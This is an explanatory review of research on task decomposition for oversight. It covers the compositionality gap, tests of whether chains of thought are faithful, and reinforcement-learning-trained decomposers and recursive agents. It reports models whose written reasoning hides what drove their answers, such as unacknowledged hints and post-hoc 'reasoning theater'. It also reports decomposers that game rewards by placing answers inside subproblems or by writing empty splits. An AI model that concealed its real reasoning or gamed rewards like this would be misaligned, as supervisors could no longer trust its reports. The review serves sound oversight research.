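One of their tests separates the effect of isolation from the effect of spelling out more steps. The task was to pick out, say, the third letter of each word in a list and join the letters. One version used separate calls, and another wrote out the same procedure as a single chain of thought. The separate calls stayed close to 100% accurate as the lists grew longer, while the single chain got worse. Each separate call could include examples of just its own small job. Each subquestion could also be answered without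 the rest of the problem, which is unusual outside puzzles.

### Knowing the parts without the whole

A model may know who wrote a book and when that author was born, and still fail when someone asks for the birth year of the book's author. Press and colleagues named this the *compositionality gap* in 2022, after testing GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measure it over the cases where a model gets both steps right separately:

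$$\text{gap} = P(\text{combined question wrong} \mid \text{both steps right})$$

The gap has persisted across several generations of models. Across four tasks with 100 examples each, Khandelwal and Pavlick found that it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between the two largest sizes. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%. Reasoning models had smaller gaps, at 18% for o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. The DeepSeek model of the same generation that does not reason at length had a gap of 41%. OpenAI has not published how o4-mini works, so it is unclear why it improved more.

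In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models that had learned single facts almost perfectly still answered questions combining two or three of them at chance level, and the gap persisted in larger models. Some of the measured gap may come from unreliable knowledge of the single facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that a model may recall a fact when asked for it alone but miss it inside a longer question. After the researchers filtered for stable facts, training on questions with a given number of steps closed most of the remaining gap for questions with that many steps but helped little with others.

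Press and colleagues proposed *self-ask* as a remedy. The model writes follow-up questions and answers them before it answers the main one, so it combines the intermediate answers in writing rather than internally. A supervisor can also check those answers.

But a model does not always need the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick examined a small Llama model's internal computation as it answered two-step questions correctly. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, they could detect the English opposite partway through the computation. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they did not detect the director's name. If such a model wrote "the director is X, and X was born in 1942", the sentence could be true without describing how the model arrived at 1942.

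### Does the answer depend on the steps?

Stated reasoning is *faithful* to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information flowing from the prompt $P$ through the chain of thought $C$ to the answer $A$, or $P \to C \to A$. If some of the information bypasses the chain ($P \to A$), the reasoning is unfaithful, and the chain may look convincing without having produced the answer.

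Researchers cannot observe the model's true reasoning, so they test for signs of a shortcut. In one test, which *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes, they cut the chain off partway and ask the model for its answer. If adding more steps no longer changes the answer, the model had probably settled on it before writing those steps. The paper warns that the timing of this decision does not prove the reasoning either faithful or unfaithful.

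*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used such tests to find out whether splitting a question helps. A model built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways: with an ordinary chain of thought, with subquestions and answers written in one text, and with isolated subquestions, which the paper calls *factored decomposition* after Ought's factored cognition.

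In the isolated version, the model first lists subquestions, some of which refer to the answers to others. It uses a separate call to answer each one that can stand alone, then inserts these answers into the remaining subquestions and repeats until it has enough information. In a final call, the model receives the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and picks one of the answer choices.

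The truncation score in the table below is higher when the model needs more of its reasoning to reach its final answer. For the corruption test, the researchers had a model insert a mistake into one step, regenerated the steps after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The reasoning never mentioned the suggestion in the samples they read, so any drop in accuracy shows that the suggestion influenced the model without the model saying so.

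| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Isolated subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions made the model react much more to a planted mistake, even when it answered them all in one text. Only answering each subquestion in a separate call gave any protection against the user's suggestion, because the prompt for a subquestion like "When did this band form?" doesn't include what the user believes. The protection was incomplete, probably because the prompts for writing the subquestions and choosing the final answer still include the suggestion.

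Isolating the subquestions lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points compared with chain of thought. The same model reached 79.7% with worked examples and no written reasoning, so the isolated version kept only about a third of the gain from chain of thought. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes repeated them instead of rewording them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues thought that training a model to decompose questions might reduce this loss. They tested only one model on four sets of questions, with prompts they had improved by hand.

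A high score on the corruption test means that mistakes in the steps tend to change the answer. This makes them worth finding for a supervisor, but it also makes any mistake the judge overlooks more likely to spoil the result. A low score is ambiguous, because the model may have either ignored the planted mistake or corrected it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish these cases. They took problems that a model had solved correctly, put a mistake in one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. On GSM8K, Google's Gemma-2-9B followed the mistake to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and nearly always carried on as if the mistake weren't there. On a collection of harder reasoning tasks, it followed the mistake 40.9% of the time. The mistakes were in numbers for the easy problems and in arguments for the hard ones,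 but when Jia and Mu altered numbers in both, the model still followed more mistakes on harder problems, reaching 64.5% on hard arithmetic. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs followed fewer mistakes overall.

### What reasoning models leave out

Training rewards reasoning models for the answers their chains lead to, so one might expect the chains to be faithful, and there is evidence that they are on hard problems. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity, and compared them with another model that read only the text.

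On general-knowledge questions, the probes could often identify the answer near the beginning, long before the text revealed it. The text still read as if the answer were undecided. On graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek-R1's internal activity and its text moved towards the answer at about the same rate. Stopping a model once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

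These results complicate task splitting, because a good decomposer splits a hard task into questions that are easy for the solver, and written reasoning seems to matter least on easy questions. If a solver knows at once that contract 57 exceeds the limit, the paragraph it writes about the contract may not have affected its answer. A judge would do better to compare the answer with the clause it cites than to grade the paragraph.

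Hints can also show what a chain leaves out. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added misleading hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and tested 12 openly available reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the share of chains that acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same chains gave results up to 13 percentage points apart. A related analysis, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), found that 11.8% of 10,506 answers that followed a hint did not mention it in either the reasoning or the final text. Checking only the final text would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the 10,506 answers.

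*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that whether a chain of thought mentions a hint may also be a poor measure of its faithfulness. An explanation always omits something, and the steps it includes may still have contributed to the answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues tested models without hints. They asked 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the hemispheres and correctly answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. But when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, its stated reason was that "south of" means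 little for places on different continents.

Such contradictions were rare in reasoning models, at 0.37% of pairs for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason at length, had the highest rate, 13.5%. A supervisor who checks one piece at a time can miss these contradictions, because each chain can look sensible alone and the change of standard is visible only when both questions are seen together. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and the tested models differed so much that newer ones may not behave the same way.

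### Judging a chain one step at a time

Faithfulness matters more for some tasks than for others. If the steps prove the answer, as in a computer-checked proof, a judge can accept it even if the model found it another way. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that had led to correct answers and found 48 logically and mathematically sound, which is enough to trust those 48 answers. When the steps only support a conclusion, as in an assessment of whether a model is safe, the judge also has to trust that the model stated its real reasons, because a consideration it left out could overturn the conclusion even if every written step is true.

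If a developer rewards each step of a chain during training and the answer does not depend on those steps, the model can learn to write better steps while giving the same answers. Separate subtasks make this less likely when a fixed program combines the results. In the contract review, for example, a program could combine the results so that the final list depends only on the confirmed answers. Radhakrishnan and colleagues had the model combine the subanswers, so it could still ignore them.

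A judge with limited time would want to concentrate on the steps that decided the answer, but these are hard to recognise from the text. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step by stopping a model just before and just after it, and letting it finish 50 times from each point. If $V(s)$ is the share of runs from the text so far, $s$, that reach the model's original answer, then the importance of the next step $a$ is

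$$A(s,a) = V(s \text{ followed by } a) - V(s)$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences about a possible mistake, and they look almost equally important. The first was about the set-up of the problem, and the chance of reaching the model's final answer did not change. After the second, about the coordinates of one point, the model found a wrong sign and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

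Only about 2% of steps changed the chance substantially in the main test, which used a small model on mathematics problems. Other models that read the text were poor at finding these steps, even after Du and colleagues trained them to do so. Of the steps that the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were important when the original answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was right. Repeating the measurement itself would have given about 72%, so most of the shortfall was not due to noise.

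A step that is unimportant in this sense can still be logically necessary. If a model would get 12 × 40 right in every run, writing down 480 does not change how likely it is to reach its answer, but the argument fails without that step. A judge verifying the argument therefore has to check such steps too. Rerunning the model shows where its answer was decided, even when nobody knows the correct answer, because the method compares each run only with the model's original answer. But it takes 50 runs for every step, and reasoning models write chains of hundreds of steps or more.

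## Training a decomposer on the correctness of the final answer

Examples of good splits for a model to imitate are scarce, but many mathematics problems have known answers. Several groups have therefore trained models to split problems by rewarding any split that leads to a right answer. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this most directly in *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability*, using a method they call divide-and-conquer reinforcement learning. They wanted to solve more competition problems that are too hard for ordinary chain of thought. No person or model checks the subproblems during training.

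### One training step

The same model acts as decomposer and solver. In one call, it reads a problem and lists subproblems without solving them. In another, it gets the problem and the full list, works through the subproblems in order, and then answers the original question. The solver can therefore see the entire problem throughout, which it could not do if it were given each subquestion in isolation.

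For each training problem, the model writes four splits and then eight solutions for each split. A program compares the 32 final answers with the known one and gives rewards by two rules:

- A solution earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- A split earns 0 if it breaks the required format or has fewer than three subproblems. It also earns 0 if none of its solutions is right although another split of the same problem led to a right one. Otherwise it earns 1.

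One of the training problems concerns three positive numbers:

$$\frac{5}{a}=b+c, \qquad \frac{10}{b}=c+a, \qquad \frac{13}{c}=a+b$$

The task is to write $a+b+c$ as a fraction in lowest terms and add its numerator and denominator. The sum is 49/6, so the answer is 55. A sensible split would clear the fractions, solve for the products $ab$, $bc$ and $ac$, recover the three numbers and add them up. Suppose the model's four splits turn out like this (the outcomes are invented):

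| Split | Subproblems | Right solutions out of 8 | Reward | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 6 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 0 | −1 |

The last column uses the same formula as DeepSeek-R1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Training reinforces A and B equally, even though A led to six right answers and B to one. It discourages D, the most successful split, because D has only two subproblems. If none of the splits had led to a right answer, A, B and C would each have received a reward of 1 just for being valid, and training would have made all three more likely.

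The model also learns from the solutions, by comparing the eight that share a split. Each right solution to A gets a value of about +0.6 and each wrong one −1.7. The only right solution to B gets +2.6. All eight solutions to C are wrong, which leaves no difference to learn from. Every word of a solution gets that solution's value, so a wrong step in a right solution becomes more likely too.

### Two ways to avoid splitting

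Liang and colleagues first rewarded a split by the average accuracy of the eight solutions, which would have ranked A far above B. Under that reward, the model began to solve problems when it was supposed to be splitting them. For the task of adding 53.463 and 12.9873 and rounding to the nearest thousandth, it put the sum under "subproblem 1" and the rounded answer under "subproblem 2", then repeated the answer in three more subproblems. Including the answer helps the solver get it right, which raises the average. They replaced this reward with a looser one, under which a split that already leads to one correct solution gains nothing from leading to eight, so there is less incentive to include the answer.

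Without a minimum number of subproblems, the model stopped writing useful ones, and the second call turned into ordinary chain of thought. This probably happened because both models in the experiment had scored higher with plain chain of thought than with splitting before training, so an empty split let the solver use its better method and earn more reward.

The reward therefore encourages the model to split a problem only when splitting produces more right answers. The minimum ensures that the output contains at least three pieces of text, but not that they are useful. In the contract review, a decomposer trained this way could write three vague questions and leave the solver to go through all 200 contracts at once.

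### How much the answers improved

The tests were four sets of competition problems. *Pass@1* is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and *Pass@32* is the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right.

| | Qwen2.5-7B: Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Qwen3-4B: Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, chain of thought | 5.6% | 24.1% | 42.7% | 72.1% |
| Before training, splitting | 0.4% | 9.2% | 40.2% | 71.9% |
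| Trained with chain of thought | 8.2% | 27.0% | 37.5% | 69.0% |
| Trained with splitting | 10.4% | 30.4% | 46.1% | 75.3% |
| "Deep" training, chain of thought | – | – | 49.9% | 76.9% |
| "Deep" training, splitting | – | – | 51.3% | 81.6% |

The headline result is that Qwen3-4B scored 8.6 points higher after training to split problems (46.1%) than after training with chain of thought (37.5%). But the model already scored 42.7% with plain chain of thought before training. Training it to split therefore gained 3.4 points, and the other 5.2 points of the gap come from chain-of-thought training making the model worse.

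In the "deep" setting, Liang and colleagues trained only on the 3,700 hardest problems and doubled the permitted length of a solution. Both methods improved, and the gap in single-attempt accuracy shrank to 1.4 points. Splitting produced shorter solutions, so fewer hit the length limit and lost their reward. Some of the original advantage may have come from these shorter solutions, though the deep setting changed the problems as well as the limit.

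The gain over many attempts held up better, at 4.7 points. With a fixed budget of 1,024 attempts, the model did best when it wrote many different splits and tried each only a few times. Different splits seem to lead the solver to different approaches, which helps if a program can pick out the right answer. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues used splitting only on problems the model usually got wrong, and the model's ordinary chain of thought improved by more than 10%. Training on splits can apparently make a model better at mathematics even if it doesn't write out subproblems afterwards.

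### What became of the subproblems

The most important result for a supervisor is that Qwen3-4B's solutions followed the split less often after the deep training. The share that went through the subproblems by number fell from 72.1% to 42.6%. When Liang and colleagues also required the numbered headings for a reward, the share rose to 92.1%, but single-attempt accuracy was 45.2% instead of 51.3%. That was still better than the 40.7% before training, so a developer can get visible structure and keep some of the improvement in accuracy.

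However, headings are weak evidence of structure. The paper includes a full solution to the problem about $a$, $b$ and $c$. Subproblem 1 is only to rewrite the equations in a more convenient form, but under that heading the model solves the whole problem and arrives at 55. It notes this but continues through the other headings anyway. Under subproblem 2, which is supposed to be a substitution, it discusses geometry and harmonic means. The solution has all the headings that the format rule requires, but a judge given the first piece would have to check the entire argument, and the later pieces contribute nothing to the answer.

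### A lemma about correct subproblems

Liang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why rewarding the final answer should also improve the work on the subproblems. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the solver gets subproblem $i$ right and 0 otherwise, and let $C$ be 1 if the final answer is right. Their lemma is that

$$\text{Cov}(s_i, C) \geq 0$$

In other words, solutions with a correct final answer get subproblem $i$ right at least as often as solutions overall. Rewarding correct final answers would then tend to reinforce correct work on the subproblems, or at least not discourage it.

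The lemma assumes that the solver works on the subproblems first, and that how well it does on them determines its chance of a correct final answer. This assumption fails for solutions that ignore the split, and for the sample solution, where the model found the answer under the first heading and wrote the other pieces afterwards.

The proof in the appendix adds an assumption of *monotonicity*, which means that if everything else stays the same, getting one more subproblem right never lowers the chance of a right final answer. From this, Liang and colleagues conclude that solutions with subproblem $i$ right do at least as well on average as those with it wrong. This doesn't follow, because the two groups of solutions may also differ in other ways.

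Suppose a solver can work carefully on only one of two subproblems. Half its solutions get only the first right, and the other half get only the second right. The final answer is right 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second. (It would be right 90% of the time with both correct and 10% with neither, so monotonicity holds.) The solver gets the first subproblem right in half of all solutions, but in only 20% of those with a right final answer. The covariance between getting the first subproblem right and getting the final answer right is $0.1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.15$. Rewarding final answers would train this solver to get the first subproblem wrong more often.

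The lemma holds if success on one subproblem is independent of success on the others, but neither the lemma nor its proof states that condition. Real subproblems often depend on each other. This usually helps, because a mistake in an early subproblem spoils the later ones, but a limit on length can make success on one subproblem reduce the chance of success on another, as in the example.

### Right answers from wrong pieces

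Even when the lemma holds, the covariance may be zero, and then the reward carries no information about the subproblem. The simplest case is a subproblem that the final answer doesn't depend on. If a split for the three equations included the question of whether they are symmetric, the solver could answer it either way and still reach 55.

The final answer may also be correct even when a piece is wrong. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives the example of a model that finds $x=-5$ instead of $x=5$ when the question only asks for $|x|$. In the contract review, a solver might read a supplier's $1.2 million contract as worth $1.4 million. Both figures are over the limit, so the final list would be the same, and training would reinforce the misreading. If the solver made the same mistake in every attempt, there would be no correct reading to compare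 it with.

A positive covariance doesn't much help someone who has to rely on the answer to a particular subproblem. Suppose a subproblem is right in 70% of all solutions and in 75% of those with a right final answer. The covariance is positive, which satisfies the lemma, but a quarter of the rewarded solutions still get the subproblem wrong.

Such errors are common in mathematics. *FAPO* (2025) tested various models before reinforcement learning and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the solutions that reached the right answer. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) used Claude to judge solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that reached the right answer, and found flawed reasoning in 26% of them. All of these flawed solutions would earn full reward. In the *FAPO* experiments, the share of flawed solutions was highest early in training and then fell, but never to zero.

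*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that answer-only rewards favour sound reasoning under certain assumptions, though it accepts that unsound reasoning can reach a right answer by coincidence. The falling share of flawed solutions fits that argument. This tendency helps a developer who wants better answers, but a judge still has to find the unsound pieces that remain.

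Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when this tendency can fail. In their simplified model of training, what matters for each step is the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{model takes the step})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{model does not take it})}$$

Training makes a step more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. A step's correctness matters only through its effect on the ratio. For example, a correct substitution might lead to a right answer only 8% of the time because the model usually gets the algebra that follows wrong, while skipping the substitution and guessing from a pattern works 12% of the time. The ratio is 8/12, or about 0.67, so training discourages the substitution. Barzilai and colleagues prove that a model that starts out weak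 can settle on wrong intermediate steps in this way. If the correct steps have the advantage, the model learns the whole correct sequence reasonably quickly.

Experiments also suggest that the final answer does not always depend on the written work. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of reasoning task. In a truncation test, the answer came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 of the tasks, and by the end of training this dependence was close to zero in 18. The dependence rose reliably only in tasks where accuracy had improved by more than 50 percentage points.

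On the tasks where the answer hardly depended on the reasoning, a model trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much as one trained to reason first. The experiment used chains of thought rather than lists of subproblems, but the reward was also for a correct final answer. A model trained only on final answers seems to rely on its written reasoning mainly when it needs that reasoning to succeed. Yu and colleagues restored the dependence by rewarding it directly, without losing accuracy.

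### Separate decomposers

A decomposer that is separate from the solver can't fall back on solving the problem in the second call. The first attempts to train one did not use reinforcement learning. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write up to three subquestions per question and trained a much smaller model, Vicuna-13B, to imitate them. GPT-3.5 then solved 67.0% of the word problems in GSM8K using the trained Vicuna's subquestions, 65.1% using its own, and 62.9% using those Vicuna wrote before this training.

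When Vicuna learned to imitate the solving instead, accuracy was only 49.0%. The researchers think splitting a question is easier for a small model to learn because it takes less knowledge than answering it. This is some evidence that models can learn to split tasks, at least for short questions whose parts are fairly obvious. In one variant of the decomposer's training, the researchers discarded subquestions that had not led GPT-3.5 to the right answer, which raised accuracy to 67.8%. This was the only check on the subquestions, and nobody judged the answers to them. They suggested reinforcement learning from the solver's results as a next step.

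Chen, Qin and colleagues took that step with a method called A²D in *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Their decomposer gets a reward if its output has the right format and a separate solver succeeds in at least one of several attempts. When they dropped the format rule and rewarded single-attempt accuracy instead, the decomposer wrote out complete solutions, as Liang and colleagues' decomposer had.

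With both safeguards in place, the decomposer wrote about two subquestions per problem, and they were very general. For a problem that involved finding how many students belong to both of two school clubs, given the membership of each, the subquestions were how to apply set theory to the information and how to turn the conditions into equations. Such subquestions may point a solver in a useful direction, but the solver still has to solve the whole problem, and a judge would have trouble marking the answers right or wrong.

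Chen and colleagues use the subquestions only as hints for training another model, the reasoner, on problems it usually fails. The reasoner averaged 26.5% accuracy on eight mathematics tests, against 23.4% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Nobody judges the subquestions during training, and the trained reasoner answers directly, so a supervisor has no subquestions to judge afterwards either. Some solutions written with the hints overlooked cases that were missing from the hints.

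*Route-and-Reason* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes R2-Reasoner, a system that splits tasks to save money. A decomposer writes the subtasks, and an allocator sends each one to one of nine models, from a tiny one that runs locally to GPT-4o. Both first learn from examples, then take turns training on whether the final answer is right. On four benchmarks, the system cut the cost of paid models by an average of 87% compared with the most accurate alternative on each. It was more accurate than that alternative on the mathematics and common-sense benchmarks and less accurate on the other two.

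This system often gives subtasks to weaker models, so it comes closer than the others to the Bonn proposal, in which a human-level model must be able to solve every subtask. Shao and colleagues tested the decomposer separately by giving all its subtasks to a small model, Llama 3 8B. On 100 mathematics problems, the small model solved 28% with subtasks from the original decomposer, 31% after the decomposer had learned from examples, and 34% after reinforcement learning. On the other three benchmarks, reinforcement learning made no difference or lowered accuracy slightly. With so few problems, the changes after reinforcement learning are too small to mean much, so there is little evidence that training on final answers made the subtasks easier for a weaker solver.

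R2-Reasoner includes an optional check in which a strong model can review and correct a weak model's answer to a subtask. This helps prevent mistakes, but scalable oversight needs a weaker judge to check a stronger model.

In all of these designs, it is hard to tell a bad split from a good split that the solver handled badly. *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) tries several ways of dividing the work among models for each split and credits the split with the average result. The average depends less on luck, but it still comes entirely from final outcomes. In *SAGE* (2026), a critic model scores the plan before the solver uses it, and the solver works without the plan if the score is too low. The critic doesn't score the solved pieces. *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026) rewards a subgoal according to how likely a fixed solver is to write the correct program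 for it, which requires a known correct program for every subgoal.

*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) rewards the decomposer only for its plan, not for the final answer. The system writes long research reports from web searches. Its decomposer is a planner that draws up a graph of searches and of intermediate summaries that combine the results, and revises the graph after seeing what the searches return. The reward depends on how closely the plan's text matches a list of points that a good report should cover, whether the searches avoid repetition, and how well the branches connect. An answerer then learns to write the summaries and the report.

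Training both parts together on a single reward for the final report gave results 3.7 to 4.7 points worse on three benchmarks than training them separately. To check that the plans themselves were better, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write reports from both planners' plans, and the separately trained planner still led by 2.3 to 3.9 points. The comparison changed both the reward and the order of training, so either could explain the difference. The method also depends on a strong model preparing the list of points in advance, so it suits tasks where a supervisor already knows what a good answer should contain.

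DecomposeR scores each intermediate summary by how similar its wording is to the points it was supposed to cover. A judge model evaluates only the final report. Hussain and colleagues acknowledge that similarity can give too much credit to incomplete content, and the system has no separate step to check claims against their sources. In a contract review, a summary that put contract 57 under the limit could score almost the same as one that put it over.

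## Training agents that delegate subtasks to copies of themselves

When a model works through all its subproblems in one text, a reward for the final answer doesn't show which subproblems it handled well. A *recursive agent* is a model that can start a fresh copy of itself on a subtask, wait for the result and use it in its own work. The copy sees only the subtask and whatever material its parent passes on, and it can start further copies. Because each subtask is a separate run with its own result, training can reward each one separately.

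Researchers mostly build these agents to complete longer and harder tasks, not to make the work easier to check. But they have had to decide what reward to give a model for a good subtask, and the Bonn proposal requires the same decision.

### A prompt that the model reads through code

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) used recursion to handle inputs too long for a model to read at once. The input is stored as a variable in a programming environment. The model sees only the input's length and a short excerpt, and writes code to search the input, split it and call a model on the pieces. In the contract review, a few lines of code could give each of the 200 contracts to a fresh copy of the model with the same question, then collect the answers in a table.

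The same kind of loop could compare all 19,900 pairs of contracts. One of their benchmarks has questions that depend on nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58 with one layer of calls to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 76 with up to three layers. Comparing every pair is therefore feasible for a model, although a judge would then have 19,900 answers to check. Qwen3-Coder, however, often did worse with more layers, because each one gave it more chances to make programming errors.

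Zhang and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to work this way. They collected 2,250 runs by a much larger model on 750 long-document tasks, discarded those that scored zero or stopped after one turn, and trained the small model to imitate the remaining thousand or so. They used only the turns of the top-level run, because they reasoned that language models can already answer questions about a short piece, and that the new skill is handling the input and knowing when to make a call. Training took the equivalent of 48 hours on one data-centre chip and raised scores on four unrelated tasks by a median of 28%. The small model learned whatever splits the larger one had used in runs that scored above zero overall.

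### A reward for every copy

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) replaced imitation with reinforcement learning and trained every copy, not only the top-level one. The agent acts by writing short programs, which can call a function that starts a copy. The copy receives a goal and returns a result, which the parent's program can store, combine with others or pass on. The parent can run several copies at once or one after another. A run produces an *execution tree*, with the original task at the root and one node for each copy. The agent decides the shape of the tree, within limits on its depth and on the number of steps each copy can take.

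An agent that works on task $X$ and directly starts the set of copies $C(X)$ earns

$$R(X) = s(X) + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|C(X)|} \sum_{c \in C(X)} s(c)$$

Here $s$ is a score from 0 to 1 for how well an agent did its own task, and $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. The bonus depends on the copies' average success, and an agent that starts no copies gets no bonus.

Suppose the root agent divides the 200 contracts between two copies, A and B. A reads its hundred contracts itself. B divides its hundred between B1 and B2, then notices and corrects a mistake by B2. The two $600,000 contracts are in different halves, so A and B both return correct lists, but the root's final list is wrong. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the rewards are:

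| Agent | Own success | Success of its copies | Reward | Value in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | −0.6 |
| A | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2 | +0.2 |
| B1 | 1 | – | 1 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 | – | 0 | −1 |

The last column subtracts a baseline, which is the average reward of the root agents in other attempts at the same task. Here, the other three attempts earned 1.4, 1.2 and 0.4, so the baseline is 1. The baseline uses root agents because each attempt invents its own subtasks, so there are usually no other agents with the same subtask as B1 to compare it with. Gandhi and colleagues prove that using the root rewards does not bias training on average, but it does add noise. A root agent can earn up to 1.4 and an agent without copies at most 1, so if all three other attempts had earned 1.4, A would have received −0.4 for perfect work.

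The root earned 0.4 for a wrong list because the bonus rewards correct parts even when the combined result is wrong. Gandhi and colleagues needed the bonus in only one of their three main experiments, to help a model that rarely delegated get started. They set $\lambda$ to 0 in the other two.

If the root started one copy per contract, each root run would generate 200 subtask runs, and training would consist almost entirely of reading single contracts. The method prevents this by giving each depth of the tree the same total weight, so the root run would count as much as the 200 subtask runs combined. In a test on a crafting game, the full method reached 89% success. It reached 75% without the equal weights, 79% when every copy received the root's reward instead of its own, and 61% with both changes.

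### Results on three benchmarks

| Benchmark | Task | Grader of the subtasks | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth | Craft an item through a chain of recipes | A program | 73% | 96% |
| Oolong-Real | Answer questions about very long game transcripts | GPT-5-mini | 0.203 | 0.320 |
| DeepDive | Answer questions that take a series of web searches | GPT-5-mini | 24% | 40% |

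The difficulty of TextCraft-Synth, the crafting game, depends on how many levels of ingredients the agent has to make first. Gandhi and colleagues trained a small model only on items with four to six levels. On items with seven to nine, the recursive agent succeeded 88% of the time and the single agent 20%, even though the single agent had enough room for the whole task. When the single agent had 25 tries and any success counted, it still solved only 48% of the hard tasks.

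The recursive agent also kept its advantage on Oolong-Real when transcripts were longer than those used in training. The training transcripts had up to about 60,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and at 175,000 tokens the agent scored 0.249 against 0.129. The DeepDive result is less certain because the test had only 50 questions, and the difference was 20 correct answers against 12.

Copies can save time when they work in parallel. On the hard crafting tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent was 2.5 times as fast as the single agent. On DeepDive it was 18 times slower, because most searches depended on the previous one's result. On an easier task, finding one relevant email, the recursive agent learned faster at first but ended up no better than the single agent.

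In the crafting game, a program can grade any subtask exactly, because the copy either made the item or didn't. On the other two benchmarks, GPT-5-mini did the grading, roughly the role of the trusted judge in the Bonn proposal. According to figures that Gandhi and colleagues cite, it scores only slightly higher on Oolong-Real than the trained agent it was judging, 0.35 against 0.32. The better final answers suggest that its verdicts were useful on average, but they don't show how many individual verdicts were right. These tasks also have definite answers, which makes them easier to grade than open-ended work.

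Unlike the solver in the Bonn proposal, the copies learn from the subtask rewards, so their training favors whatever answers the judge rates highly. Another model, Kimi K2.5, was trained more like the proposal in that only the top-level agent learned while its workers stayed fixed, according to Gandhi and colleagues.

### Criteria written before the work starts

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of reward has three weaknesses. A right-or-wrong mark cannot distinguish good work from barely adequate work, calling a judge for every copy takes a lot of compute, and a copy can do a subtask well even if the subtask wasn't worth creating. In their method, SERA, the parent writes a short list of weighted criteria when it delegates a subtask. The list is final before the copy starts, so the parent cannot fit it to the result.

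For contracts 101 to 150, B might write three criteria: every contract has a yearly sum with a cited clause (weight 0.5), totals for several years are given as yearly amounts (0.3), and every supplier's name is on the list (0.2). If the copy fully meets the first, half meets the second and misses the third, it scores $0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65$. A copy that fails to complete the subtask scores 0 regardless of the criteria. The copy's score is its reward, while the root's reward still comes from a program that checks the final result.

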